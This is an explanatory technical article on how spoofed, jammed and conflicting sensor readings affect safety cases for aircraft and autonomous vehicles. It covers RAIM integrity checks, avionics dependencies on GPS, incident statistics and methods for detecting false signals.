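# Spoofed and conflicting sensor readings in safety cases for autonomous vehicles and aircraft

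## Safety cases, sensors and the ways a reading can be false

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers of aircraft systems and automated cars write safety cases so that someone else, usually a regulator, can check their reasoning before the public depends on the system. Much of that reasoning assumes that sensor readings are close to the truth. Spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a forged signal that it processes as real, breaks this assumption. Sensors can also give misleading readings without an attack, and two working sensors can contradict each other.

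In July 2024 the crew of an Airbus A320 leaving Cyprus reported a "severe map shift" and the failure of a separate navigation system, according to The Wall Street Journal (2024). In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, Hunt (2026) describes a map shift as the aircraft's position on the cockpit screen moving miles from the actual flight path, though the aircraft itself has not gone off course.

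A driverless car could enter a junction on a green light and brake to a halt with traffic behind it because its sensors report a solid object just ahead, even though the road there is empty. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, survey attacks of this kind and report that a capable attacker can add or remove single objects while leaving the rest of the scene intact. They also complain that researchers rarely establish whether the car would then do anything dangerous.

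A safety case for an autonomous vehicle or an aircraft has to show that a person or a system will catch a false sensor reading in time, or that the reading will do little harm if it is missed.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a safety case as documented evidence joined to a structured chain of arguments. Regulators are adopting the same form. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would require a manufacturer to set out claims, arguments and evidence that its system is free from unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity" in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A small part of a safety case for the aircraft leaving Cyprus might read as follows.

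- Claim: a false satellite position cannot take the aircraft off its cleared path without the crew noticing in time to correct it.
- Argument: the flight computer compares the satellite position with one worked out from ground beacons, and the crew stop using the satellite position when the two differ by more than a set distance.
- Evidence: simulator trials with false positions, records of flights through affected regions, and an analysis showing that the beacon channel uses no satellite data.

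The argument depends heavily on the analysis at the end of the third line. If the second channel gets its clock time or starting position from the satellites, the comparison checks satellite navigation against itself. The Cyprus crew lost a separate navigation system as well as their map, and a reviewer of that aircraft's safety case would want to know whether the two losses were a coincidence.

Hodge and colleagues add that a safety case needs evidence that the system will stay safe in service, as well as evidence that engineers built it properly, because its surroundings change during its working life. The vehicle therefore has to keep checking, while it operates, that the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

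### How the sensors arrive at a reading

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, give a position by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its own location and the moment of sending. The signal travels at the speed of light, *c*, so the delay gives the distance; from 20,000 km up, the trip takes about 0.07 seconds. The receiver's own clock is not accurate enough for this, and its error *b* becomes a fourth unknown beside the three coordinates of the position *x*. For a satellite at a known place *s*, the receiver measures

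distance measured = |*x* − *s*| + *c* × *b*

and it needs at least four satellites to solve for all four unknowns. An error of one microsecond in a delay changes that distance by 300 metres. Because the same calculation yields the time, a false signal can corrupt an aircraft's clock together with its map. The signals are also very weak on arrival (Hunt compares their strength to a couple of light bulbs), which makes them easy to overpower, and the ordinary civil GPS signal carries no proof of who sent it.

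A lidar measures distance by sending out a short laser pulse and timing the echo, though some designs use a continuous beam. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface 30 metres away, because the light has travelled about 60 metres there and back. Repeating this in many directions, many times a second, builds up a cloud of points that traces the shapes around the car. In the simplest designs, the detector registers any suitable flash of light that arrives while it is active, whatever its source. An extra return can therefore look like a surface that isn't there, and a real surface can look like open space if its return is missing.

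Learned perception identifies objects such as pedestrians in point clouds and camera images. Engineers train a neural network on many examples that people have labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Given a new image, the network produces a list of objects, each with a location, a type and a score. Nobody has written a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, and a high score doesn't guarantee that one is there. Planning software uses the list to choose a path, and low-level controllers steer and brake to follow it, so errors in the list affect how the vehicle moves.

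The guarantees in a safety case apply within the operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which engineers designed an automated system. Hodge and colleagues warn that nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside it. Their example is a network that recognises traffic signs in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign falls outside the domain, so the safety case does not cover it. A rare European sign falls inside, but the network may have been trained on only a handful of images of it and may well misread it.

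### Five situations behind a bad reading

Safety engineers know the **broken sensor** best. A camera fails, or its mounting works loose and blurs the image. A dead camera is easy to notice if something checks for it, and Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher recommended such a check in *Impact of security on safety* for a research vehicle they analysed. Slow deterioration is harder to spot. Engineers can estimate a failure rate in both cases, because hardware wears out in similar ways across thousands of units and repair records show how many have failed. Design mistakes are an exception, because every unit has the fault from its first day. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit.

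A **working sensor in conditions it handles badly** will usually pass its own self-test, so a warning has to come from outside the sensor, for instance from a monitor that judges image quality. A network trained on daytime images may do poorly at night, and rain or fog may be worse than the designers anticipated. Satellite receivers also face difficult conditions. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), written for airlines by their trade association, lists solar storms and signals reflected off buildings alongside jamming and spoofing. Developers can estimate a rate here too, using the hours of fog per year and the number of objects missed per hour of fog, but a figure from a desert city is of little use for a foggy port.

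**Jamming** drowns out a real signal so that the sensor has nothing usable to read. It is normally obvious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), calls the effects "typically immediate and noticeable" for the crew. In November 2026, for example, seven crews bound for Amsterdam reported disrupted GPS during what Dutch controllers think was jamming, and IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) records that all of them landed safely. Airlines in IATA's data programme lost GPS about 28 times per thousand flights in 2021 and 57 times in 2025, though the 2025 figure is provisional. A rate that doubles in four years is a poor basis for a forecast, and EASA holds that nobody can currently predict the interference or its effects.

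During **spoofing**, a sensor keeps delivering readings, but they are false. IATA notes that this sometimes happens without any cockpit warning. Crews tend to find out from side effects. Garmin's *Suspected Spoofing*, a page from an avionics manual, tells pilots to suspect it when the aircraft jumps on the moving map, when ground speed does not fit airspeed and the expected wind, or when the autopilot issues unexpected commands in level flight. The effects can also begin late and outlast the false signal, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide for pilots, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026). Spoofing has no failure rate that can be estimated from wear or weather, because its likelihood depends on what other people want and are able to do.

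The last category is **two working sensors that disagree**. An inertial navigation system, which adds up accelerations from a known starting point, drifts over time, so after an ocean crossing it may differ from a correct satellite position by several miles with nothing broken. On the road, a radar may return a strong echo from a metal bridge overhead while the camera shows a clear lane. Flight decks often have monitors that compare positions from different sources and alert the crew to a mismatch, according to NBAA, the American business-aviation association. Where a system makes such comparisons, developers can log how often mismatches occur and work out afterwards which sensor was right. The alert does not identify the correct sensor during the flight or drive, and a spoofed receiver beside a healthy inertial system can set off the same alert as ordinary drift.

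These categories are harder to tell apart in flight than in theory. EASA says that no crew alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing and that each can produce side effects typical of the other. When a Royal Air Force jet carrying the British defence secretary flew near Russia in May 2026, AFP's *Jet carrying UK defence secretary had signal jammed near Russia* (2026) reported jamming, which the ministry confirmed. The BBC's analysis of flight data, published in Portuguese as Gazeta's *A guerra invisível que está confundindo sinais de GPS*, describes spoofing in which the jet's broadcast position moved 300 km within seconds, to a lake near St Petersburg. A false position points to spoofing, but both may have been present. The same report describes a private pilot over the Arabian peninsula who at first mistook a mixture of the two for a fault in his own aeroplane.

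### Why spoofing strains ordinary safety analysis

Ordinary safety analysis lists what can go wrong, gives each item a severity and a likelihood, and adds backup equipment until the dangerous combinations are rare enough. Spoofing can be added to this list fairly easily. Bloomfield and colleagues took a standard hazard review of their research vehicle and added malicious acts to the possible causes, so a hardware fault and an attack could both be listed as causes of the same hazard. They had to estimate likelihood differently, because it depended on the attacker's capability. They assumed an expert attacker, reasoning that anyone can buy the car once it is on sale and practise on it.

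A forged GPS signal can appear valid to the receiver. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses measurements from more satellites than the receiver needs to test whether the measured distances agree on a single position, so one faulty satellite stands out from the rest. According to Garmin's manual, the false source affects every signal in use when a receiver is completely spoofed. If those signals agree with one another, RAIM has no outlier to detect. The FAA (2015) told an industry standards committee that RAIM was "only partially effective" against spoofing, and Durieux and Taylor (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, still describe receivers as often accepting spoofed signals as valid.

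Random faults occur on quiet roads in proportion to the traffic there, whereas an attacker can wait for a more dangerous moment. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how falsified data could trigger the emergency brake "at opportune moments", and give the middle of a junction as an example of a bad place to stop. For airliners, however, CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air traffic service providers, states that nobody is directly targeting civil operators; their aircraft fly through interference near conflict zones. Because this exposure depends on location, an analyst can treat it somewhat like bad weather. But placing spoofing outside the operational design domain helps a safety case only if the vehicle, or its crew, can tell that the spoofing has begun.

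The most damaging effect of spoofing is on backup equipment. Suppose that each of two position sources fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one hour out of 100 million. But if a single forged signal corrupts both, the chance of losing both is the chance of encountering that signal. Engineers call this a common cause, and it can go unnoticed for years in a safety argument that once looked sound. The FAA's 2015 slides listed ground proximity warning among the other onboard systems that reduce the hazard from spoofing. Modern ground proximity warning systems take the aircraft's position from GNSS, and EASA now lists false "pull up" alerts among the effects of interference. EASA therefore asks manufacturers to assess what happens when several systems go wrong at once.

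### Integrity, missed detections and false alarms

Accuracy describes how close a reading usually is to the truth. Integrity is how much a user can trust the reading, and it includes a timely warning when the reading should not be used. Aircraft broadcast a rough measure of integrity with their position. On the scale EASA (2026) describes, 11 means the true position lies within 7.5 metres, and 0 means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles. EASA maps probable jamming by looking for low values across many aircraft. To find spoofing, it looks for successive positions that would require a physically impossible speed. This makes sense because a receiver can report an entirely false position with high precision.

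Any check on a reading can accept a false reading, which is a missed detection, or reject a true one, which is a false alarm. Reducing one type of error usually increases the other. For example, a monitor might compare two position sources whose normal disagreement is random, with a standard deviation of 100 metres (the numbers here are invented). If it raises an alarm when the sources differ by more than 300 metres, it rejects a true reading about once in 370 comparisons and misses a false position 400 metres off about 16% of the time. If engineers widen the limit to 500 metres, false alarms fall to about one in 1.7 million comparisons, but the monitor misses the same 400-metre error 84% of the time.

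The chance of missing an error depends on its size. Engineers can work out how often equipment faults cause errors of each size, but an attacker who forges a signal chooses the size, so an average over past faults proves little. It is sounder to state the largest error that could go undetected and show that the vehicle would survive it. In its slides, the FAA relied on air traffic controllers to detect "grossly erroneous navigation", which leaves open what happens with smaller errors.

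False alarms also carry risks, because a vehicle that rejects a reading must do something next. An automated car's last resort is the minimal risk condition, a stable state, often a stop, that the driving system reaches when it cannot continue. (The terminology is shifting, and a May 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would put "mitigated risk condition" into part of the draft UN Regulation No. 185.) The vehicle that Bloomfield and colleagues studied made an emergency stop whenever its cruise control failed, and they classed frequent emergency stops as a hazard in their own right. Aircraft cannot stop in the air, so a crew that rejects the satellite position must still find a runway with whatever navigation remains.

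## How false satellite positions spread through an aircraft

An airliner's satellite receiver sends position, altitude, speed and time over a data bus to many systems besides the map. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), produced by 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, identifies at least 16 essential aircraft systems that depend on GPS. Crews cannot isolate the receiver from the rest of the aircraft, which OPSGROUP regards as a major problem. Many pilots believe that deselecting GPS as an input to the flight management computer switches the receiver off, but it protects only that computer.

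### Position: flight management and inertial units

The flight management computer estimates the aircraft's position and guides it along the planned route. Older models use position sources in a fixed order, starting with GPS, then distances from several radio beacons, the direction and distance of a single beacon, the inertial system, and finally dead reckoning from speed and heading. Newer models are designed to select the most accurate source. Neither design helps much against spoofing, because a spoofed receiver can report high integrity and the computer then selects it. The aircraft may drift or turn off its route without the crew noticing at first. In September 2023, a spoofed aircraft almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance, near an active missile base. Several crews told OPSGROUP that a shifted map had nearly led them to land on the wrong parallel runway.

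A false satellite position can prevent the computer from using radio beacons to detect the error. The computer keeps a table of beacon locations and uses its estimate of the aircraft's position to choose which ones to tune. If that estimate is 300 km off, it tunes beacons near the wrong place and rejects the ones nearby as too distant. The FAA warns pilots about this problem in its Aeronautical Information Manual. The safety case sketched earlier for the aircraft leaving Cyprus needed a beacon channel that used no satellite data, and such a computer would not provide one even if every beacon were working.

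A traditional inertial system takes no GPS data, so a false position can enter it only if the crew use that position to align the system on the ground. Many units built since about 2010 are hybrids, which use GPS to correct their drift. A hybrid position can follow a false GPS position, and flight management computers that receive a hybrid position usually select it. The unit also calculates a purely inertial position, which still drifts but is not affected by the false signal. The Cyprus crew lost a separate navigation system along with their map, and hybrid updating is one way a single forged signal could cause both losses.

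### Time, messages and the broadcast position

The receiver also sets the aircraft's clock, which has jumped into the past or well into the future during spoofing. Crews and controllers exchange text messages over a data link, and the aircraft uses this clock to timestamp its messages. The effect of a false time depends on the network. One network compares the timestamp with the time on the ground and may reject the message or end the connection. Another does not compare them, so messages still go through, at worst with a delay warning.

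Over oceans, aircraft automatically send time-stamped position reports, and ground systems may discard reports with the wrong time. Controllers must then leave more space around the aircraft, which CANSO says can also keep nearby aircraft from their best altitudes. These effects can occur far from any interference. One oceanic control sector told OPSGROUP that GPS failures affected 3% of its traffic in June 2024, up from 1% in January.

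Aircraft broadcast their position to controllers and to each other through ADS-B. This system takes the position directly from GPS and has no alternative input, so a false position reaches people whose own equipment never picked up the forged signal. The jet carrying the British defence secretary appeared to be over a lake in Russia while broadcasting a speed of 11 km/h. More than 100 passenger aircraft in the area broadcast wrong positions that day, according to El Mostrador's *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS*, a BBC World Service report in Spanish. Controllers with radar can spot the mismatch between an aircraft's broadcast position and its radar position.

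Modern emergency beacons transmit a position from their own GPS receiver, which is just as easy to spoof. But rescue satellites also calculate the beacon's location separately, from the time and frequency at which its signal arrives. In several cases in 2024, that calculation made it possible to find the true location when the transmitted one was false.

### Terrain warning and weather radar

A basic ground proximity warning system measures height with a radio altimeter pointed at the ground, so GPS spoofing does not affect it. The enhanced version, also called a terrain awareness and warning system, looks ahead by comparing the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of terrain and obstacles. If GPS fails, it can take its horizontal position from the inertial system, but it still relies on GPS for altitude. If that altitude is false, the system can wrongly calculate that the aircraft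 is about to hit the ground. Tanja Harter, president of the European Cockpit Association, told the BBC that many pilots report false commands to climb, even at 37,000 feet, which is higher than any mountain on Earth.

The weather radar on some aircraft uses GPS data from the terrain warning system to remove ground echoes from its display. Crews have reported large thunderstorms directly ahead that did not appear on the display, and some looked for lightning instead. OPSGROUP cautions that radio interference with the radar itself may explain some of these cases.

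False terrain warnings occurred before the current rise in spoofing. The FAA recorded some in May 2010 that were caused unintentionally by a re-radiator, a device that repeats satellite signals where reception is poor.

### What outlasts the interference

Some effects should end when true signals return. For example, an aircraft that stopped broadcasting its position during jamming can resume once its receiver has a good position again. But OPSGROUP found that enhanced terrain warning does not work correctly after spoofing even when GPS is available again, and crews report data-link and weather radar problems long after leaving the area. The FAA's resource guide for pilots, published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, therefore advises crews to keep checking their position against non-satellite sources and to have an independent time reference, as Ryan reports in *FAA Updates GNSS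 Interference Guide Months After First Release*.

The receiver itself can also appear to recover while it still holds false data. It stores the orbit of each satellite, with a time stamp that shows how long the data remain usable. OPSGROUP describes a plausible worst case:

1. During spoofing, the receiver stores false orbits for satellites that are really below the horizon, with time stamps a few hours in the future.
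2. The aircraft leaves the area. The receiver locks on to the real satellites overhead, whose stored orbits are correct, and both position and time look right.
3. An hour or more later, some of the satellites with false orbits rise. The receiver does not replace the stored data, because their time stamps are later than those of the true data.
4. It combines real signals with false orbits. At first its checks can exclude one or two bad satellites, but the position gets worse as more of them rise and the good ones set.

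A warm restart does not help because it leaves the stored orbits in memory, but a cold restart erases them. Some receivers have had to go back to the manufacturer. OPSGROUP suspects that false orbits stayed in memory on United Airlines flight 83 from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The aircraft was spoofed near the start of the flight and its recorded track was erratic for the whole journey, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. A receiver standard now in preparation would require receivers to recover after the aircraft leaves the affected area, according to EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026).

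### Why a false "pull up" is dangerous even when the crew know

In April 2024, an aircraft with permission to land was turning towards the runway at 1,800 feet in clear weather when its ground proximity warning sounded. According to CANSO, the crew abandoned the landing and climbed without clearance to 6,500 feet, although the published missed approach procedure stopped at 2,000 feet. By luck, no other aircraft was above them. The crew had followed their training, because a genuine warning leaves no time to investigate.

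Even when a crew recognise a "pull up" warning as false and stay on course, it can suppress a genuine warning about another aircraft, because terrain warnings take precedence over traffic alerts. The noise also distracts the crew during approach and landing, when distraction is most dangerous. In some cases OPSGROUP reviewed, the warnings continued from cruising altitude to the runway.

Repeated false warnings do more damage. Suppose crews on some route hear 200 false terrain warnings for every true one (an invented figure). A pilot who ignores all of them will be right 99.5% of the time, and each false warning strengthens the habit. The equipment's false alarms then lead the crew to miss real dangers. Ron Hay, who heads the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that colleagues regularly get such warnings and that the "true danger" is that this is becoming normal. The FAA guide warns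 that pilots' trust in cockpit systems is hard to regain, and that both pilots and organisations may come to tolerate more risk.

Crews sometimes silence the warning with the terrain inhibit switch instead, one commercial pilot told Hunt. OPSGROUP advises inhibiting the look-ahead function before spoofing begins, if an approved procedure allows it. This is reasonable at cruising altitude, where there is no terrain to hit. The radio altimeter still gives some protection, but with less warning time. The crew must remember to restore the look-ahead function before they descend towards high ground, and it may not work properly even then.

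It is hard to establish how often false positions lead to danger. CANSO published reports for 2024 from one unnamed region of airspace beside a conflict zone. Of 2,653 jamming and spoofing reports, 32 mentioned a ground proximity warning and 9 an uncoordinated climb, one of which brought two aircraft too close together at about 38,000 feet. These are small fractions, though CANSO believes that many events go unreported. Hay told Hunt that passengers need not worry about safety. But OPSGROUP called the loss of reliable terrain warning its greatest concern, because it could undo decades of work to stop aircraft flying into the ground under full control. The low numbers show that crews and controllers usually cope, but they are little guide to what will happen when a warning is real.

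### How many flights, and who is counting

| Place and period | Count | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| World, January 2024 | about 300 a day | Spoofed flights, estimated from ADS-B broadcasts (OPSGROUP) |
| World, August 2024 | about 1,500 a day | The same |
| World, spring 2026 | about 900 a day | Flights affected by GPS interference, from GPSWise (Hunt) |
| Baltic, 2024 and 2025 | 17,243 and 59,447 | Spoofing cases, from SkAI Data Services (El Mostrador) |
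| Gulf, January, February and March 2026 | 14, 99 and 5,381 | Flights with spoofing, from SkAI Data Services (El Mostrador) |
| One unnamed region, 2024 | 799 spoofing, 1,854 jamming | Controllers' reports, based on what crews told them (CANSO) |
| Finland, 2025 | 1,704 | Reports of GPS reception interference (Hunt) |

The Gulf figure rose about 54-fold between February and March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Cases in the Baltic more than tripled in a year. SkAI Data Services, a Swiss company that runs the tracking site GPSWise, supplied both sets of figures.

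According to OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), SkAI and the Zurich University of Applied Sciences produced the 2024 estimates by searching ADS-B positions collected by the OpenSky Network for flights that appeared at known false locations. This method doesn't depend on pilot reports, but it misses some spoofing, and OPSGROUP says the true number could be significantly higher. Jamming just before the spoofing also hides where a flight was when the spoofing began. Of the 41,000 flights spoofed between 15 July and 15 August 2024, analysts could assign only 17,000 to a region. Regional rankings therefore probably understate spoofing in places such as the Turkish Black Sea coast, where jamming more often comes first.

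Pilots' reports have a different bias. They include jamming, which the ADS-B estimates of spoofing leave out, but they depend on the crew noticing a problem and taking the time to report it. CANSO says that no clear rules require crews to report, and that they sometimes report only the more severe effects.

Published totals also mix jamming with spoofing. CANSO cites OPSGROUP for a rise from 300 incidents a day to more than 3,000 during 2024, including jamming, whereas OPSGROUP's own headline figure is 1,500 spoofed flights. The 2026 estimate of 900 a day covers "GPS interference" without separating the two. This is lower than the August 2024 figure, but August was a peak month and the definitions may differ, so the comparison is not evidence that spoofing has declined. The 2026 estimate also doesn't include every loss of GPS. At IATA's provisional 2025 rate of 57 losses per thousand flights,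 fewer than 16,000 flights would produce 900 losses.

### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight from Baku to Grozny crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. According to Hunt's summary of the preliminary report, which Kazakhstan's transport ministry published in February 2025, the pilots encountered electronic interference, lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings near Grozny, where fog made it difficult to land using beacons. After two failed attempts, they turned back towards Baku. During the return, the aircraft lost its primary control systems and crashed while the crew attempted an emergency landing.

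Losing GPS does not disable an aircraft's flight controls. In October 2025, Russian President Vladimir Putin said that missiles fired by Russian air defences at a Ukrainian drone had exploded near the jet and caused the crash. Benoit Figuet, SkAI's founder, told Hunt that interference was not the primary cause but had prevented the crew from landing at Grozny. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation thinks the aircraft would very likely have landed an hour earlier without the interference. That is his judgement about what might have happened, and fog was also a factor. The crash is weak evidence that false positions bring aircraft down, but better evidence that losing a means of navigation matters most when something else is already wrong. According to FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference*, investigators have not established whether jamming contributed to a fatal crash in New Mexico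 in May 2026.

### One input behind functions assessed separately

Terrain warning systems are partly meant to catch navigation errors, but a forged satellite position can both cause an error and prevent the system from detecting it. If the forged position has taken the aircraft off course, the look-ahead function may be using the same false data. The crew can then rely only on the radio altimeter, what they can see outside and the air traffic controller.

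Spoofing may also affect the controller's equipment. ADS-B shows the false position. Multilateration locates aircraft by comparing when their signals reach several ground stations, and most versions use GPS to synchronise the stations' clocks. Some radars also stamp their data with GPS time. In CANSO's region, only one report in 2024 involved a radar, so controllers there could nearly always help crews, who needed their directions 513 times. But a safety case that relies on the controller as an independent check has to show where the controller's equipment gets its time.

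Assessing the affected systems one by one will not reveal their combined effect, and assessing every combination is impractical, since sixteen systems that either work or fail give 65,536 combinations. It is easier to assume that the shared position, altitude and time inputs are all false at once, then trace them through every function that uses them. This analysis must include indirect routes, such as the beacon table and the weather radar's link to the terrain warning system, and any false data that remain in memory afterwards. Spoofing may leave the aircraft in a condition that, in OPSGROUP's view, no captain would accept before departure. CANSO adds that newer software increasingly relies on satellite navigation even in backup systems, so a software update can create a dependence that was absent when engineers first assessed the aircraft.

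## Detecting false satellite signals

A forged signal does least harm if the receiver detects it before the false position and time reach the rest of the aircraft or car. Receivers already check their own readings, but the standard check is designed to detect faulty satellites. It compares signals from different satellites, so it has little inconsistency to detect when one forger controls all the signals.

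### How a receiver checks its satellites

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) cannot detect a fault with only four satellites, because the receiver can calculate a position and clock error from any four distances, even wrong ones. According to *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (2024), the receiver needs five satellites to detect a single fault and six to identify the faulty satellite.

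The receiver starts from a rough guess of its position and calculates the distance it should measure to each satellite. The differences between the measured and expected distances form a list *y*. For small corrections,

*y* = *G* *x* + *n*

where *x* holds the corrections to the position and clock, and *n* is noise. *G* is the geometry matrix. It has one row per satellite, which shows how much that satellite's distance changes when the receiver moves a metre in each direction or its clock shifts by the equivalent of a metre. The receiver then finds the corrections that fit best, in the sense of leaving the smallest sum of squared misfits. If all the satellites are equally noisy, this least-squares fit is

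*x̂* = (*G*ᵀ*G*)⁻¹ *G*ᵀ *y*

The remaining differences between the measurements and the fit are the residuals, *r* = *y* − *G* *x̂*. The receiver adds up their squares, divides by the noise variance σ² and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. With ordinary noise, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each satellite beyond the minimum, so engineers can set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate.

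In a simplified example with invented numbers, a receiver on a straight track needs to find only its position along the track and its clock error. It uses five satellites, with two low in the sky ahead, one overhead and two low behind. Moving forward a metre shortens the distances to the satellites ahead by a metre, lengthens those to the satellites behind by the same amount and leaves the overhead distance unchanged. The true corrections are zero and σ is 5 metres, but the table omits the noise itself to keep the sums simple. All distances in the table are in metres.

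| Satellite | Row of *G* (position, clock) | One fault: *y* | One fault: residual | Forgery: *y* | Forgery: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, A | −1, 1 | 0 | 2 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Ahead, B | −1, 1 | 0 | 2 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Overhead, C | 0, 1 | 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind, D | 1, 1 | 0 | −18 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Behind, E | 1, 1 | 40 | 22 | 1,000 | 0 |

When satellite E alone is wrong by 40 metres, the best fit puts the receiver 10 metres too far forward, with a clock error worth 8 metres. The squared residuals add up to 880, and dividing by 25 gives 35.2. This is above 25.9, the threshold for one false alarm in 100,000 tests, so the receiver raises an alarm. It can then leave out each satellite in turn. The remaining four agree perfectly only when E is left out, so the receiver excludes E. If the fault is 30 metres instead, the result is 19.8, so the receiver raises no alarm and its position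 remains wrong by 7.5 metres.

### The protection level

Some faults will pass the test, so the receiver also calculates a protection level, a bound that the position error should exceed only with a stated, very small probability. Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) describes the classic method. A fault in one satellite may move the calculated position a long way while barely changing the residuals, so the receiver finds the satellite with the highest ratio of position error to change in the residuals. It then calculates the position error from the largest fault in that satellite that would still pass the test, and adds a margin for noise in the other satellites.

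A textbook chapter, *Advanced RAIM*, gives a more general formula. The protection level *PL* is the value that satisfies

2*Q*(*PL*/σ₀) + Σ *p*ₖ *Q*((*PL* − *T*ₖ)/σₖ) = *P*

*Q*(*u*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *u*, and *P* is the risk designers accept of a larger error occurring without an alert. The term before the sum covers ordinary noise, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the position calculated from all satellites. Each term in the sum covers one possible fault, with probability *p*ₖ. For each fault, the receiver recalculates its position without the suspect satellites. The new position has standard deviation σₖ, and *T*ₖ is the largest gap the receiver accepts between it and the all-satellite position.

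In the five-satellite example, σ₀ is 2.5 metres. Leaving out one of the low satellites gives a σₖ of 3.0 metres and a *T*ₖ of 8.0 metres. If each satellite has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault and *P* is 2 in 10 million, the protection level is about 16 metres.

The receiver compares this figure with an alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate. For satellite-guided approaches down to about 200 feet, the chapter gives limits of 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically, a *P* of 2 in 10 million per approach, and 6 seconds to raise an alert. The limits for basic RAIM are much wider. Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* lists 2 nautical miles over oceans and en route, 1 near airports, and 0.3 on approaches without vertical guidance.

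### Why a consistent forgery passes

Suppose a forger wants to move the calculated position and clock by *d*. A receiver that had really moved by *d* would measure distances that differed by *G* *d*, so the forged signals add *G* *d* to *y*. The least-squares fit becomes

(*G*ᵀ*G*)⁻¹ *G*ᵀ (*y* + *G* *d*) = *x̂* + *d*

because (*G*ᵀ*G*)⁻¹ *G*ᵀ*G* is the identity matrix. The new residuals are

*y* + *G* *d* − *G* (*x̂* + *d*) = *y* − *G* *x̂* = *r*

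If the spoofed signals give distances that all match one false position, the receiver's position fit shifts by the whole displacement and the residuals do not change. Lowering the detection threshold would only produce more false alarms. Over large displacements, the relation between position and distance is no longer exactly linear, but distances calculated for the false position still agree with one another.

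The last two columns of the table show this for a displacement of 1,000 metres. The receiver reports a position that is wrong by that distance and still calculates a protection level of 16 metres. Once the readings have passed the test, the receiver calculates the protection level from the satellite geometry, the noise model and the assumed fault rates, without using the readings themselves.

Spoofing can violate the assumption about how many satellites can be wrong at once. Classic RAIM assumes at most one. The more general formula allows several, but only if each fault has a known probability and leaves enough unaffected satellites to calculate a second position. When every signal is false, no unaffected satellites remain. For faults that the receiver cannot monitor, the chapter subtracts their probability from the accepted risk. If spoofing occurred on one approach in a million, its probability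 would be five times an accepted risk of 2 in 10 million, and no protection level would satisfy the equation. A safety case that relies on a protection level should therefore state that the level is valid only if the signals are not spoofed.

### What several constellations add

Advanced RAIM uses satellites from several constellations, such as GPS and Galileo, on two frequencies. With up to thirty satellites in view, it can check for several faults at once, including one that affects a whole constellation. The faulty signals from a constellation can agree with one another even without an attacker, and the chapter mentions two such cases in the Russian GLONASS system. The receiver can detect these faults by comparing positions calculated with and without the suspect constellation. If an attacker forges GPS signals but not Galileo signals, this comparison clearly reveals a false displacement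 of a kilometre.

If the forger imitates both constellations, the Galileo satellites add rows to *G*, and the fit absorbs *d* as before. The chapter treats simultaneous faults across constellations as unlikely enough to ignore in aviation. This assumption is reasonable for systems with separate ground control, but a forger can cause false readings in both at once.

*Extending RAIM* adds distances measured from Wi-Fi and mobile-phone networks, along with data from inertial sensors. It does not assume the network signals are trustworthy, because the attacker in its model can forge or replay them too. The extra sources still help because the attacker has to make more measurements agree.

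### Power, direction and clock jumps

Other checks examine the signal itself. A forged signal strong enough to drown out the genuine ones raises the received power, which *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (Clements, Yoder and Humphreys, 2022) describes as easy to detect. A forged signal closer to normal strength leaves less evidence. Receivers can also look for the distortion that appears when true and false signals overlap, but reflections from buildings distort signals too, so this check tends to perform poorly on vehicles moving through cities.

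A multi-element antenna can measure the direction a signal comes from. If two elements are half a wavelength apart (about 9.5 cm for the main GPS frequency), a signal travelling along the line between them reaches one element half a cycle before the other, while a signal arriving at right angles to that line reaches both at once. Genuine satellites produce a range of timing differences that match their positions in the sky, whereas signals from a single transmitter all show the same difference. The receiver can therefore detect forged signals even when the distances they imply are consistent with each other. It can also combine the elements' outputs so that signals from the suspect direction largely cancel. Clements and colleagues call multi-antenna detection effective but say carmakers dislike the added cost and drag.

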